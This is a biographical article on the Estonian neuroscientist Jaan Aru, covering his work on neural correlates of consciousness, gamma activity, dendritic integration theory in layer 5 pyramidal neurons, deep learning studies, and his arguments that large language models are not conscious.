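# Jaan Aru: a consciousness researcher's career between brains and AI

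## Training and the search for consciousness in the brain, 2004–2014

Jaan Aru (born 1984) is an Estonian neuroscientist and an associate professor at the University of Tartu's Institute of Computer Science. He first looked for the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience, later moved into artificial intelligence, and now compares brains with artificial neural networks. In *Esildis ja põhjendus akadeemikukandidaadi Jaan Aru esitamiseks tehisaru valdkonnas* (2025), the University of Tartu's nomination of Aru for the Estonian Academy of Sciences, the institute described his main aim as understanding how AI differs from the human brain and how AI could use the brain's working principles.

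Consciousness here means subjective experience. It differs from intelligence, because a system might solve hard problems without feeling anything. If someone pinches your arm, a scientist can follow the signal from the skin to the brain and record the activity that goes with pain, but the recording does not explain why the pinch feels like anything. Aru (2024) used this example in *Sekeldused ja seiklused teadvuseteaduse ja tehisaru tihnikutes*, an essay he wrote on receiving an Estonian state science prize, and recalled that the puzzle had drawn him to science in 2004.

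Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. In the textbook description, a neuron takes in signals through branches called dendrites, combines them in its cell body and sends electrical pulses down a fibre, the axon, to other cells. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, contains billions of neurons of several hundred types. The thalamus lies in the middle of the brain and connects with all parts of the cortex.

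A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of much simpler artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, and developers set the weights by training the network on data. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a deep neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Aru now argues that such models are almost certainly not conscious, but in his first decade of research he studied people.

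### Tartu, Berlin and Frankfurt

Aru graduated from the Hugo Treffner Gymnasium, a secondary school in Tartu, with a gold medal in 2004. According to the CV at the end of his 2024 essay, he studied psychology at Humboldt University in Berlin until 2008. From 2009 to 2014 he was a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and Goethe University Frankfurt, graduating summa cum laude.

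In Frankfurt he worked with Wolf Singer and Lucia Melloni, whose earlier findings gave them both an interest in the question he took up. Singer and Charles Gray had reported in 1989 that neurons in the visual cortex of cats fire in fast rhythms that depend on what the animal is shown. Melloni, Singer and others had found in 2007 that when people consciously perceive something, activity in distant parts of the cortex becomes synchronized. Both results encouraged the idea that rhythm and synchrony are related to awareness.

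In his doctoral thesis, *Distilling the neural correlates of conscious perception*, Aru (2013) described the problem of consciousness as a clash between two views of the same brain. From the outside, it was a very complicated machine of firing cells and chemical signals, while from the inside there was the experience of lightning, thunder and a little fear. No known law of nature explained how the two views fit together.

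Aru took his degrees in Germany, but by 2009, the year he began his doctorate, he was publishing with the psychologist Talis Bachmann, whom the University of Tartu blog introduces as its professor of cognitive and forensic psychology. Their two papers that year studied visual masking, in which an experimenter flashes a target and then, a fraction of a second later, a second image that often keeps the viewer from seeing the first. They measured electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), focusing on gamma activity, the fast rhythms from roughly 30 cycles a second upwards. One paper linked a visible target to an early rise in gamma power. The other reported that boosting gamma activity could leave the target out of awareness.

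Those findings are hard to reconcile, and the wider evidence was also mixed. *Binding binding*, an earlier theoretical article by Bachmann, cites experiments in which gamma activity rose when people became aware of a masked image, and others in which unattended images also triggered gamma bursts. Aru and Bachmann continued to collaborate, and in 2020 they helped write a theory of consciousness based on single brain cells.

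### What the standard comparison picks up

Most researchers who wanted to study consciousness in the laboratory began with its neural correlates. The neural correlate of an experience is the smallest set of brain events that together suffice for it. In *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness*, Singer recalled that a few decades earlier scientists had thought the search futile. Better recording technology and a simple method, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1989, made it look practical. Researchers keep the stimulus the same and compare brain activity between trials on which people notice it and trials on which they do not.

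In 2012 Aru, Bachmann, Singer and Melloni published "Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness", which became a chapter of the thesis. Suppose an experimenter flashes the same faint picture a hundred times and the viewer reports seeing it on fifty. The paper explains why differences in brain activity between the seen and missed trials cannot be assumed to belong to the experience, even though the light reaching the eye is the same.

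Part of the difference arises before the picture appears. The brain's alpha rhythm, at about ten cycles a second, makes the visual cortex alternately more and less excitable. Experiments by Mathewson and colleagues and by Busch and colleagues, both from 2009, had shown that the phase of this rhythm when the picture arrives helps determine whether the viewer sees it. More of the fifty seen trials will therefore have a favourable phase, and the comparison will show a difference in alpha phase that precedes any experience of the picture.

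More differences arise after the experience, because a viewer who has seen the picture can recognise it, remember it and prepare to report it. Quiroga and colleagues had found neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that fire when a patient recognises a picture and stay silent when the patient does not. People who have lost this region still see the world from moment to moment but lack the memory of it. Aru and his co-authors therefore concluded that the firing is a consequence of the experience, although the simple comparison would make these cells strong candidates for its neural basis.

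So the comparison yields a mixture of the experience's prerequisites, its actual correlate, and its consequences. The authors credited the point about prerequisites to earlier work by Bachmann and the point about consequences to work by Melloni and Singer, and they noted that de Graaf, Hsieh and Sack had also drawn these distinctions. The 2012 article added a fuller case and a plan for separating the three.

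Timing alone cannot separate the brain activity underlying an experience from its prerequisites and consequences. Activity before the picture appears is clearly a prerequisite, and activity two seconds after a brief flash is probably a consequence. But the memory cells respond after about 300 milliseconds, within the window in which most groups were looking for consciousness, and a prerequisite may stay active while the experience lasts. The difficulty of telling them apart could explain why the field had so many rival answers. Pitts (2014) listed EEG candidates ranging from the alpha phase before the stimulus to a late wave called the P3. Aru and his co-authors suspected that some of the early candidates were prerequisites and some of the late ones were consequences.

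They doubted that any single experiment could isolate the correlate, and proposed several that would narrow it down:

- To remove prerequisites, bring the same faint picture to awareness by different routes, for instance by attention in one condition and by expectation in another. Attention tends to strengthen sensory responses and expectation to weaken them. Activity that differs between the routes, while people see equally well, probably belongs to the route. Activity common to both stays in the running.
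- To remove consequences, study people with brain damage, or disturb an area briefly with magnetic pulses. If experience survives the loss of an area, its activity was not part of the correlate. The pulses must change some other behaviour, because otherwise they may simply have been too weak.
- Vary a consequence directly, for example by comparing trials on which people must store the picture in memory with trials on which they already hold it there.

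Melloni and colleagues had tried part of this in 2011. A difference between seen and unseen trials at around 100 milliseconds disappeared when viewers knew what to expect, and the late wave disappeared when they already had the target in mind. A component at about 200 milliseconds remained in both cases.

The argument raised problems for some prominent theories, including global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of something when a network of frontal and parietal areas makes it available to the rest of the brain. Much of the theory's support came from the simple comparison, and Aru and his co-authors thought the frontal activity might instead reflect reporting or effort. They cited work in which magnetic pulses to the frontal cortex changed people's deliberate control over an ambiguous image but did not affect its spontaneous flips. They did not consider the question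 settled, because patients with frontal damage need a stronger stimulus before they report seeing it.

The first remedy also has a weakness. It assumes that the correlate looks the same however an experience comes about, but Melloni's own data showed that the timing shifted with expectation. If the correlate varies with how the experience arises, an experimenter who keeps only what is common to every case could discard it.

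Aru and Bachmann, in *Beyond the Simple Contrastive Analysis*, later edited a collection of articles by researchers looking for better designs.

### Gamma activity in patients' visual cortex

Aru's main test of the new approach concerned gamma activity. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a review of brain rhythms and awareness, describes how influential the "40 Hz hypothesis" had been. The hypothesis is that neurons in different places bind their signals by firing in step in the gamma range, and that this synchrony is a neural correlate of conscious perception.

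A more local version had gained support in 2009, when Fisch and colleagues recorded from electrodes placed directly on the visual cortex of epilepsy patients. Some electrodes responded to one category of picture, often faces. The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes a sharp, non-linear response at these electrodes when patients recognised what they saw, starting about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Fisch and colleagues took this local gamma activity to reflect conscious perception itself. But they had compared recognised with unrecognised pictures, the comparison that "Distilling" had questioned.

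Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, therefore changed awareness in two separate ways. The six patients at the University of Bonn had epilepsy that drugs did not control, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The team used 62 electrodes free of epileptic activity.

The patients looked for a person in grey photographs that the researchers had partly covered with visual noise. In each of eleven blocks, they first studied half of the block's photographs in clear form, for three seconds each. They then saw noisy versions of all the block's photographs for 150 milliseconds each, mixed with pictures that showed only a background. After each picture, they had to judge whether the person was male or female, and then say whether they had seen a person at all.

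The experiment varied the amount of noise, which set how much evidence reached the eye, and prior knowledge, which depended on whether the patient had already studied the clear picture. Less noise and prior knowledge each made patients report seeing the person more often, and the two gains did not differ significantly. Aru found the same pattern in 24 healthy volunteers, and again in a group of eight who used an eleven-point scale to rate how clearly they saw the person. If local gamma activity reflects conscious perception, it should therefore rise with both less noise and prior knowledge.

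It rose with only one. Seven electrodes, in five patients, responded more strongly to pictures with a person than to empty backgrounds.

| Comparison | Electrodes with higher gamma activity |
|---|---|
| Person seen vs. not seen | 5 of 7 |
| Less noise vs. more noise | 6 of 7 |
| Clear picture studied beforehand vs. new picture | 0 of 7 |

The top row reproduces what Fisch and colleagues had found and, taken alone, would support their conclusion. The other two rows suggest that gamma activity in these areas follows the quality of the incoming evidence, and accompanies seeing because better evidence usually leads to seeing. This interpretation would make gamma activity a prerequisite of awareness. It would also fit Gray and Singer's earlier observation that such activity occurs in anaesthetised animals.

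The evidence is limited because it comes from only seven electrodes and the conclusion rests on the absence of an effect. The team calculated that it had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent change in gamma activity, so it could have missed a smaller one. The clearest responses were between 70 and 150 cycles a second, above the range that Fisch and colleagues had analysed, although the team argued that both ranges belonged to one broad response. Familiar pictures might also have dampened neural activity and so hidden a real increase, but Aru and his co-authors answered that repeating degraded pictures normally strengthens the response.

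Perry (2016) provided independent support using a different method. In *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, he used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, while 25 people looked for faces in scrambled images. For images at the threshold of visibility, gamma activity did not differ significantly between trials on which people saw a face and trials on which they did not. Gamma activity did change with the amount of face information in the image. Perry's result is in one respect stronger than Aru's, since even the simple comparison of seen and unseen trials showed no significant difference, though MEG is less precise than electrodes on the cortex.

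These results did not address the older idea that consciousness depends on synchrony between distant brain areas, and the Bonn electrodes were too sparse to test it. Aru tested it in the next chapter of his thesis, using MEG to record 24 healthy volunteers as they viewed the same pictures. Average synchrony across the brain rose when people had prior knowledge but showed no similar rise when the picture was clearer. This counted against a hypothesis that Singer and Melloni had proposed, though Aru allowed that synchrony might operate on a scale too fine for MEG to detect. He defended the thesis in June 2014, with Singer among the three examiners.

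Melloni has kept testing such ideas on a larger scale. In 2025 she was co-senior author of a study that tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole. According to the German science news service idw, the results challenged both theories, and the study did not find the lasting synchrony in the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts.

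## Deep learning in Tartu and brain cells in Berlin, 2014–2020

Aru writes on his website that he returned to Estonia in 2014 to work with artificial intelligence, and that he also supervised virtual reality projects. He joined the Computational Neuroscience Lab at the University of Tartu, led by the physicist Raul Vicente. According to *Raul Vicente*, a profile on the robotics website Robohub, Vicente had been a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, where Aru did his doctoral work. In his own Robohub profile, *Jaan Aru*, Aru wrote that understanding how brains create intelligent behaviour could be a shortcut to building intelligent machines. He and Vicente also used an artificial network to study the brain.

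### Two networks play Pong

In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues studied what happens when two learning programs play a video game with or against each other. They had released a first version in November 2015, with Aru and Vicente among its eight authors.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards in the form of numbers, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Google DeepMind had recently trained a program of this kind, the deep Q-network, to play many Atari games at a superhuman level from only the screen images and the score. For each possible action, the network estimates the total reward that will follow, counting later rewards for less. This estimate is the action's Q-value. Training moves it towards a target:

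target = r + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose the estimate for moving up was 0.3, no reward followed, and the best Q-value on the next screen is 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the target is 0.45, so training raises the estimate.

The Tartu group gave each paddle in Pong its own deep Q-network. A paddle could move up, move down, stand still or serve, and the two networks affected each other only through the game. A player that let the ball past always received −1. The researchers varied only ρ, the reward for getting the ball past the opponent.

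| Value of ρ | Reward for scoring | Reward for conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Pong) | +1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the left player scores three times and the right player twice, then with ρ at 1 the left player ends with +1 and the right with −1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. With ρ at −1, both end with −5. A miss by either player now lowers both totals equally, so each player can improve its total only by keeping the ball in play.

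After 50 rounds of training, each of 250,000 time steps, the agents played differently in the two settings. The rivals served quickly and kept hitting angled shots off the walls, while the partners passed the ball horizontally in long rallies. The partners also put off serving, since they could only lose points by playing. In some rallies both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and bounced the ball straight across. This position reduced the risk from their occasional random moves, because a paddle at the edge can stray in only one direction.

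Intermediate values of ρ gave mixed results. At −0.5, the left player would lose 3.5 points and the right player 4 for the same five balls. Both would do best to keep the ball in play forever, but a player likely to miss soon would lose fewer points by scoring first. Even at −0.75, the pair never reached the horizontal passing strategy in two games.

The group also found that training a network against another learning network worked better than training it against the game's fixed, built-in opponent. A network trained the first way beat one trained the second way by an average of 21 to 2. The losing network had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, which did not work against other opponents.

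The study uses "cooperation" in a narrow sense. The reward scheme gave the partners identical interests, so they did not communicate or give anything up for each other. Tampuu and colleagues acknowledged that they had extended the method to two players in the simplest way, and that the rivals overestimated their rewards, usually predicting values near 0.5 when evenly matched players should expect about zero.

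### Matching a network's layers to the visual cortex

The second study returned to gamma activity. Earlier work had shown that in networks trained to recognise images, as in the visual cortex, early stages respond to simple features such as edges and later stages to complex ones. Researchers had matched the networks' layers to brain areas using brain scans, and to moments in time using magnetic recordings. In *Activations of deep convolutional neural networks are aligned with gamma band activity* (2018), Kuzovkin, Vicente and colleagues, with Aru as the last author, looked for the brain rhythms that follow the same progression.

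They used recordings from 100 epilepsy patients in Grenoble and Lyon. Surgeons had implanted 11 to 15 thin electrodes in each patient for medical reasons. Each electrode had 10 or 15 contacts, which gave 11,293 recording sites. The patients saw each picture for a fifth of a second and pressed a button whenever a fruit appeared. The researchers analysed the recordings for 250 other pictures, of houses, faces, animals, scenes and tools. They gave the same pictures to AlexNet, a widely used neural network. Its five convolutional layers detect visual patterns, and the three fully connected layers after them combine the results from across the image.

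A brain signal and a layer of artificial neurons have no common unit, so the team compared them indirectly. For each recording site and each layer of AlexNet, they made a table of how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed. If a site and a layer both respond similarly to two faces and differently to a face and a house, their tables will correlate. The team then checked whether sites in early visual areas matched early layers and sites in higher areas matched later ones. A score of 1 would mean that the two orders agreed perfectly.

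Gamma activity between 31 and 70 cycles a second gave the best match, with a score of 0.60 from 50 to 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A version of AlexNet with random weights scored 0.16, which was not statistically significant, so the match depended on training. Faster gamma activity also aligned with the trained network, but more weakly. The slower rhythms did not align after the team corrected for the number of tests.

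The match came from two broad groups, the lower visual areas with the five convolutional layers and the higher areas with the fully connected layers. Kuzovkin and colleagues found no significant alignment within either group, so the result does not show a layer-by-layer correspondence. The network also explained only part of the variation in the brain's responses.

In AlexNet, signals travel only forwards, from the image to the answer. The researchers had expected gamma activity to match the network because other studies suggested that gamma rhythms carry signals from lower to higher visual areas. This fits Aru's earlier finding in Bonn that gamma activity followed the quality of the incoming evidence. But the study of the French patients did not compare seen with unseen pictures, so it did not test consciousness.

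Aru and Vicente later turned to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. "Mind the gap" (2023), which they wrote with Labash and Corcoll, discusses the challenges facing deep learning approaches to this ability. The University of Tartu lists it among Aru's most important AI papers.

### Berlin and the two-ended neuron

By 2018 Aru was tired of consciousness research, he recalled in his prize essay. He took a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European research grant, to work with Matthew Larkum at Humboldt University in Berlin until 2020. He planned to study how the cortex computes. Larkum had been a professor there since 2011 and had earlier worked in the laboratory of the Nobel laureate Bert Sakmann, according to the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin.

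A colleague advised Aru not to bother talking to one of the postdocs, Mototaka Suzuki, who often ran his experiments at night and for a while kept a bed in the laboratory. Aru went to see him anyway. At their first meeting, Suzuki showed him data on how anaesthesia affects single brain cells, and Aru could not stop thinking about the result.

The cells were layer 5 pyramidal neurons, large cells whose bodies lie deep in the cortex. Short basal dendrites spread around the cell body, and one long apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the brain, where it branches into a tuft. The basal dendrites mainly receive signals from the senses, while the tuft mainly receives signals from within the brain. These include feedback from higher cortical areas and input from the higher-order thalamus, the parts of the thalamus that do more than relay signals from the senses.

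The tuft was a puzzle. If a dendrite were a passive cable, signals would fade on the way down, and those from the tuft would hardly affect the cell's firing. Yet the top layer of the cortex has the highest density of excitatory connections of any layer. In 1999 Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann reported that the cell has two separate places where it adds up signals, one at the cell body and one near the top of the apical dendrite. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, described how signals from the tuft can reach the cell body:

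1. Inputs to a thin branch of the tuft set off a local electrical spike. A single spike of this kind does not reliably make the cell fire.
2. Spikes from different branches add up near the point where the apical dendrite first divides, and open calcium channels there.
3. The resulting calcium spike makes the cell body fire a burst of pulses.

A burst is much more likely when both ends receive input at about the same time. For example, if you are expecting a friend on a foggy street, the cell would respond most strongly when signals about the faint outline of a person reach the basal end as signals about your expectation reach the tuft. Larkum (2013) based a general account of the cortex on this property, and noted that most computer models still treated a neuron as a single simple unit.

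### The anaesthesia experiment

General anaesthesia removes consciousness even though neurons can still fire and sensory signals still reach the cortex. It disrupts feedback, the signals that travel from higher areas back to lower ones. Suzuki and Larkum looked for the reason inside layer 5 neurons in mice.

They used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. With a tiny optical probe, they lit only the far end of the apical dendrites to imitate incoming feedback, and measured electrical activity along the dendrites down to the cell bodies. They did this in awake mice and in mice under three different anaesthetics. To find what keeps the two ends connected in an awake animal, they blocked two types of receptor on the cells, one for glutamate and one for acetylcholine, and in another test inactivated a nucleus of the higher-order thalamus with the drug muscimol.

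| Condition | Effect of light on the apical dendrites |
|---|---|
| Awake | Cell bodies fire rapidly |
| Isoflurane, urethane, or ketamine with xylazine | Little or no firing |
| Awake, receptors blocked | Signal fails to reach the cell body |
| Awake, higher-order thalamus inactivated | Signal fails to reach the cell body |

The two ends of the cell were "decoupled" under anaesthesia. According to the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, this would explain the selective loss of feedback if feedback travels mainly through apical dendrites. The last two rows of the table suggest that the thalamus keeps the two ends coupled by activating these receptors.

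### Dendritic integration theory

Suzuki and Larkum published their discovery in *Cell* in 2020. Aru thought the article was too technical for most consciousness researchers to read, and saw his role as working out what the discovery meant for them. That year he published dendritic integration theory with Suzuki and Larkum, and he developed it in a second paper with Bachmann and Suzuki.

According to the theory, we are conscious when activity circulates in a loop. Layer 5 neurons combine sensory signals at one end with context at the other, and send the result to the higher-order thalamus. The thalamus sends signals back to the apical dendrites, which keeps the two ends of the cells coupled, and spreads the activity to wide areas of the cortex. When the two ends decouple, the loop breaks, and the person does not experience sensory signals even if they still reach the cortex.

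The loop was meant to join research on the state of consciousness, such as being awake or anaesthetised, which concentrated on the thalamus, with research on its contents, such as seeing a face, which concentrated on the cortex. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, had already argued that state and contents meet in layer 5 neurons, which exchange signals with both structures. They cited an experiment in which activity in one touch area of the cortex reached another by way of the thalamus, but not when the researchers chemically inactivated the thalamic part of the route.

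The Berlin finding was less novel than Aru remembers. He recalls it as completely unexpected, because nobody had thought that mechanisms of consciousness might lie inside cells. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had speculated in 1994 that bursting layer 5 cells might correlate with awareness. Bachmann (2015), in *How a (sub)Cellular Coincidence Detection Mechanism Featuring Layer-5 Pyramidal Cells May Help*, had used the two-ended neuron to explain visual masking and illusions, and Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, had proposed that anaesthetics act through the apical end. Suzuki and Larkum added the observation of the connection failing inside the cell, which Aru made the centre of a theory of consciousness.

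### What the theory predicts

The theory's boldest prediction is that cortical processing is unconscious if it does not involve layer 5 pyramidal neurons. The theory also offers an explanation of masking, which Aru and Bachmann had studied in 2009. A first image starts the loop, but a second image reaches the cortex before the signal returns from the thalamus. The returning signal then boosts the second image, and the viewer never sees the first.

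Two earlier experiments from Larkum's group link the apical dendrites to perception. In the first, Murayama and Larkum (2009) directed puffs of air at the hind limbs of rodents. The response in the apical dendrites was four times as strong in quietly awake animals as in anaesthetised ones, and fourteen times as strong when the animal moved its limb. In the second, Takahashi and others (2016) trained mice to lick when they detected a weak touch on a whisker. Activity in the apical dendrites predicted which touches the mice would detect, and when the researchers boosted this activity, the mice sometimes licked without any touch.

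Aru and colleagues suggested that these mice had felt an illusory touch, and called the interpretation bold but highly plausible. But a lick shows only that the animal responded as if it had been touched. The brain might register a touch and trigger a lick without any experience. Aru had raised the same problem in 2012 about people's reports, and it is harder to solve in animals, which cannot describe what they feel.

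### Cause or accompaniment

If decoupling causes unconsciousness, it should occur whenever consciousness disappears. *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) provides some support. In mice under different anaesthetics, layer 5 pyramidal neurons began to fire in synchrony across large distances, while no other type of cortical cell did so consistently. The change coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness. Suzuki and Aru add that activity in the apical dendrites stopped matching activity in their cell bodies at the same time, and that another group had seen a similar mismatch during bursts of brain waves in non-REM sleep. They propose decoupling as the common mechanism of unconsciousness under anaesthesia and in non-REM sleep.

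A later finding in mice complicates this proposal. Seignette (2026), in *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states*, a conference abstract from Humboldt University, reported that during REM sleep, activity in the apical dendrites fell while the cell bodies fired as much as before or more. People most often report vivid dreams from REM sleep, so a sleeper whose cells look decoupled may well be having experiences. The drop in apical activity is particularly hard to reconcile with the suggestion Aru and colleagues made in 2020 that dreams arise mainly from the apical end of the cells. The finding suggests that decoupling alone is a poor marker of unconsciousness, but it does not refute the theory, because nobody knows what the mice experienced and weaker activity in a dendrite does not prove that its signals fail to reach the cell body.

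Timing cannot establish cause, because anaesthetics have many effects at once. In January 2026, *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* described another way an anaesthetic can quieten the same cells, through potassium channels. The drugs also do not always spare incoming signals. The review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* discusses experiments in which high doses of isoflurane reduced a rat's thalamic response to a whisker touch from sustained to brief.

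A stronger test would change the coupling itself, either by decoupling these cells across the cortex without an anaesthetic to see whether the animal loses consciousness, or by restoring the coupling under anaesthesia to see whether it wakes. So far, Suzuki and Larkum have decoupled cells in awake mice, but in a limited part of the brain. Other groups have partly restored consciousness in anaesthetised monkeys and minimally conscious patients by stimulating the central thalamus. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that it is unknown whether this stimulation worked by recoupling layer 5 neurons.

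Some critics doubt the theory's assumptions about the thalamus and the cortex. Several anaesthesia researchers have argued that changes in the thalamus are only a by-product of changes in the cortex. Others question whether consciousness needs the cortex, because cats and rats without one behave much like intact animals, and epilepsy patients remain conscious after surgeons remove large parts of theirs. Suzuki and Aru mention the second objection but set it aside, replying that at least some kinds of consciousness probably involve the cortex.

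Apical amplification theory, a rival built on the same cells, also holds that input to the tuft strengthens a cell's response to the senses, but dendritic integration theory puts more weight on states of consciousness. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* modelled a brain signal that appears when people become aware of a sound, and found results consistent with both theories. Such results support the importance of the two-ended neuron but don't favour Aru's account of it.

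Aru's distinction between prerequisites and correlates applies to his own theory. If the thalamus couples layer 5 neurons all over the cortex at once, coupling may be a general prerequisite for experience, like being awake. Coupling could also help determine what a person experiences if the thalamus can couple some cells and leave others decoupled, which would make it a better candidate for the correlate. Aru, Bachmann and Suzuki favoured this second possibility in 2020 but said that experiments had not yet shown how locally the thalamus could control coupling.

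Suzuki and Aru accept that the hypothesis may be wrong, and see it as an advantage that experiments can test it. Larkum's group is continuing that work in a European Research Council project running until December 2027. In the project description, Humboldt University of Berlin's *Dendro-somatic Coupling and global neuronal signaling*, it is still a hypothesis that this coupling influences how information flows around the brain.

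## The case against conscious AI, 2020–2026

Aru, who now helps lead the University of Tartu's Natural and Artificial Intelligence Lab, moved back from Berlin to Tartu in 2020 and became an associate professor the following year. Language models soon made him doubt an assumption behind his own theory.

In 2020, Aru published dendritic integration theory, which ties consciousness to the coupling of the two ends of certain brain cells. He took it for granted at the time that consciousness is a computation, and he recalled in his prize essay that this was a default assumption nobody discussed. If it is true, anything that carries out the same computation is conscious, whether it consists of cells or computer chips. Philosophers call this view computational functionalism.

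Functionalists have a strong case. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, cite the philosopher David Chalmers's principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. If surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with artificial parts that responded to every signal exactly as the originals did, you would talk and behave as before. It is hard to say at which replacement your experience would fade.

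In the summer of 2022, language models often answered "yes" when people asked whether they were conscious, and some AI researchers took the possibility seriously. Aru thought the evidence was far too weak, but he had no good reply based on his own theory, because if consciousness depended only on the thalamus and two-ended neurons, engineers could write both into a program. He later described this position as "We are cooked" in *BI 231 Jaan Aru*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired.

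### The shallow brain hypothesis

He began by arguing that brains and AI systems are less alike than they look. He and Mototaka Suzuki had discussed one difference in Berlin around 2018 and assumed someone would soon publish it. By mid-2022 nobody had, so they wrote it up with Cyriel Pennartz as "How deep is the brain? The shallow brain hypothesis", which appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2023.

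A deep network passes its input through many layers in order, sometimes hundreds. Neuroscientists often describe the cortex in a similar way, and in 2018 Aru's own group found a rough match between a network and the visual cortex. Aru accepts that the brain has a hierarchy, but two anatomical facts make it much flatter than a deep network. Low-level areas of the cortex connect directly to high-level ones. Every area, from the primary visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex, also sends signals straight to the higher-order thalamus, which can influence every area in return.

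A signal can get from one end of the cortical hierarchy to the other in two steps through the thalamus. From the thalamus's position, the cortex is a single broad sheet. Aru compares the thalamus to a conductor who keeps the orchestra together, though he warns against imagining a little person inside it doing the thinking.

Language models also contain shortcuts, called residual connections, which carry information past intermediate layers. But their layers run in a fixed order, and the models have no central structure that exchanges signals with every layer.

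Aru regrets putting "hypothesis" in the title, because the connections are established anatomy. The word still seems fair for part of the claim, since the anatomy shows which routes exist but not how much of the brain's processing uses them.

The shallow brain hypothesis is a limited answer to people who think AI could be conscious, because engineers can copy an architecture. Aru imagined an AI researcher asking what would happen if someone built a system that had a thalamus and two-ended neurons and ran exactly the computation Aru's theory describes. Aru could either accept that the system would be conscious or look for a mistake in his assumptions.

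Aru chose to look for the mistake, because such a system would be only software and he was no longer sure that consciousness could be software. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1990 that a computer model of a tsunami does not make anyone wet. Functionalists usually reply that a simulated calculator really does add, and that consciousness may be more like adding than like getting wet. Aru saw that Searle's argument had not persuaded computer scientists, and he wanted a biological one. A neuron in a dish can grow new branches, connect to other neurons and fire, whereas an artificial neuron is a piece of code. But he conceded that none of the leading theories of consciousness explained why this difference should matter.

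### An argument in Montreal

Aru took about a year to start writing these ideas down. He was prompted by a talk at a workshop in Montreal, in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads AI research at Google, said that AI systems are conscious too and that the brain contains no "fairy dust". This made Aru very angry. The next morning he had breakfast with Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine, a neuroscientist at the University of Sydney, and whenever the conversation drifted, he brought it back to AI. They talked for four hours, and the conversation led to a joint paper.

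Agüera y Arcas's case goes beyond the remark about fairy dust. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, he recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce by following coded instructions, and argues that DNA is literally a program. He accepts that cells and personal computers compute in different ways. But if life is computation, consciousness could depend on life and still be computation. Aru later accepted a version of this point.

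### The 2023 paper, tested against the AI of 2026

In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (2023), Aru, Larkum and Shine concluded that large language models are not conscious and probably will not be soon. They argued that the models have poor inputs, lack the brain structures linked to consciousness, and are not alive. They gave little weight to what chatbots say about themselves, because the models learn how people describe experience from text written by conscious people.

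Every animal has what biologists call an Umwelt, the part of the world it can perceive. Honeybees see ultraviolet light and some snakes detect infrared, both of which are invisible to humans. A language model received only coded text, and Aru and his co-authors thought its inputs differed from ours more than a bat's do.

That description no longer fits the leading models, which take in images and sound as well as text. Many also work as agents, using software to carry out tasks, and each action changes the input they receive next. The authors had expected models to gain richer inputs and already cited PaLM-E, a language model that used data from a robot's sensors. They argued that inputs alone do not produce consciousness. A person in a flotation tank has almost no sensory input and remains conscious. They held that a system must first be an agent with its own needs and goals before it can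 have an Umwelt.

This reply moves the argument from inputs to agency, and the AI of 2026 is harder to dismiss on that ground. AI agents pursue goals, although those goals come from their training and their users' instructions. A functionalist could add that people did not choose their basic drives either. To exclude such agents, Aru needs to distinguish having a goal from having a need, and that distinction depends on his argument about life.

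Many theories link consciousness in mammals to loops between the cortex and the thalamus, and to the arousal systems that keep an animal awake. The 2023 paper lists what language models lack: two-ended neurons, a central thalamus, arousal systems and a global workspace for sharing information.

Most of this list still holds, but the global workspace was always the weakest item. Aru and his co-authors noted that some AI systems already had something like one, and that supporters of global workspace theory ought to consider a system with a computationally equivalent workspace conscious. In July 2026, Boykey Sidley reported in *Crossed Wires* that an unplanned "mental workspace" had emerged inside Anthropic's model Claude. A workspace in this sense need not do everything the theory requires, but it is no longer safe to assume that language models lack one just because nobody designed it.

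The contrast between one-way networks and looping brains has also become less sharp. Signals in a language model travel forwards while it produces a word, but that word then becomes part of its next input. A model that reasons at length repeats this loop thousands of times. The loop differs from the dense loops inside the brain, and scientists disagree about whether the difference matters for consciousness.

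Aru no longer relies on this argument. He said on the podcast that it may not be worth insisting on dendritic integration and thalamic loops, because programmers could reproduce both. He now describes dendritic integration theory as an inspiration for younger researchers to build theories on neurobiology, and says he never meant it to be definitive.

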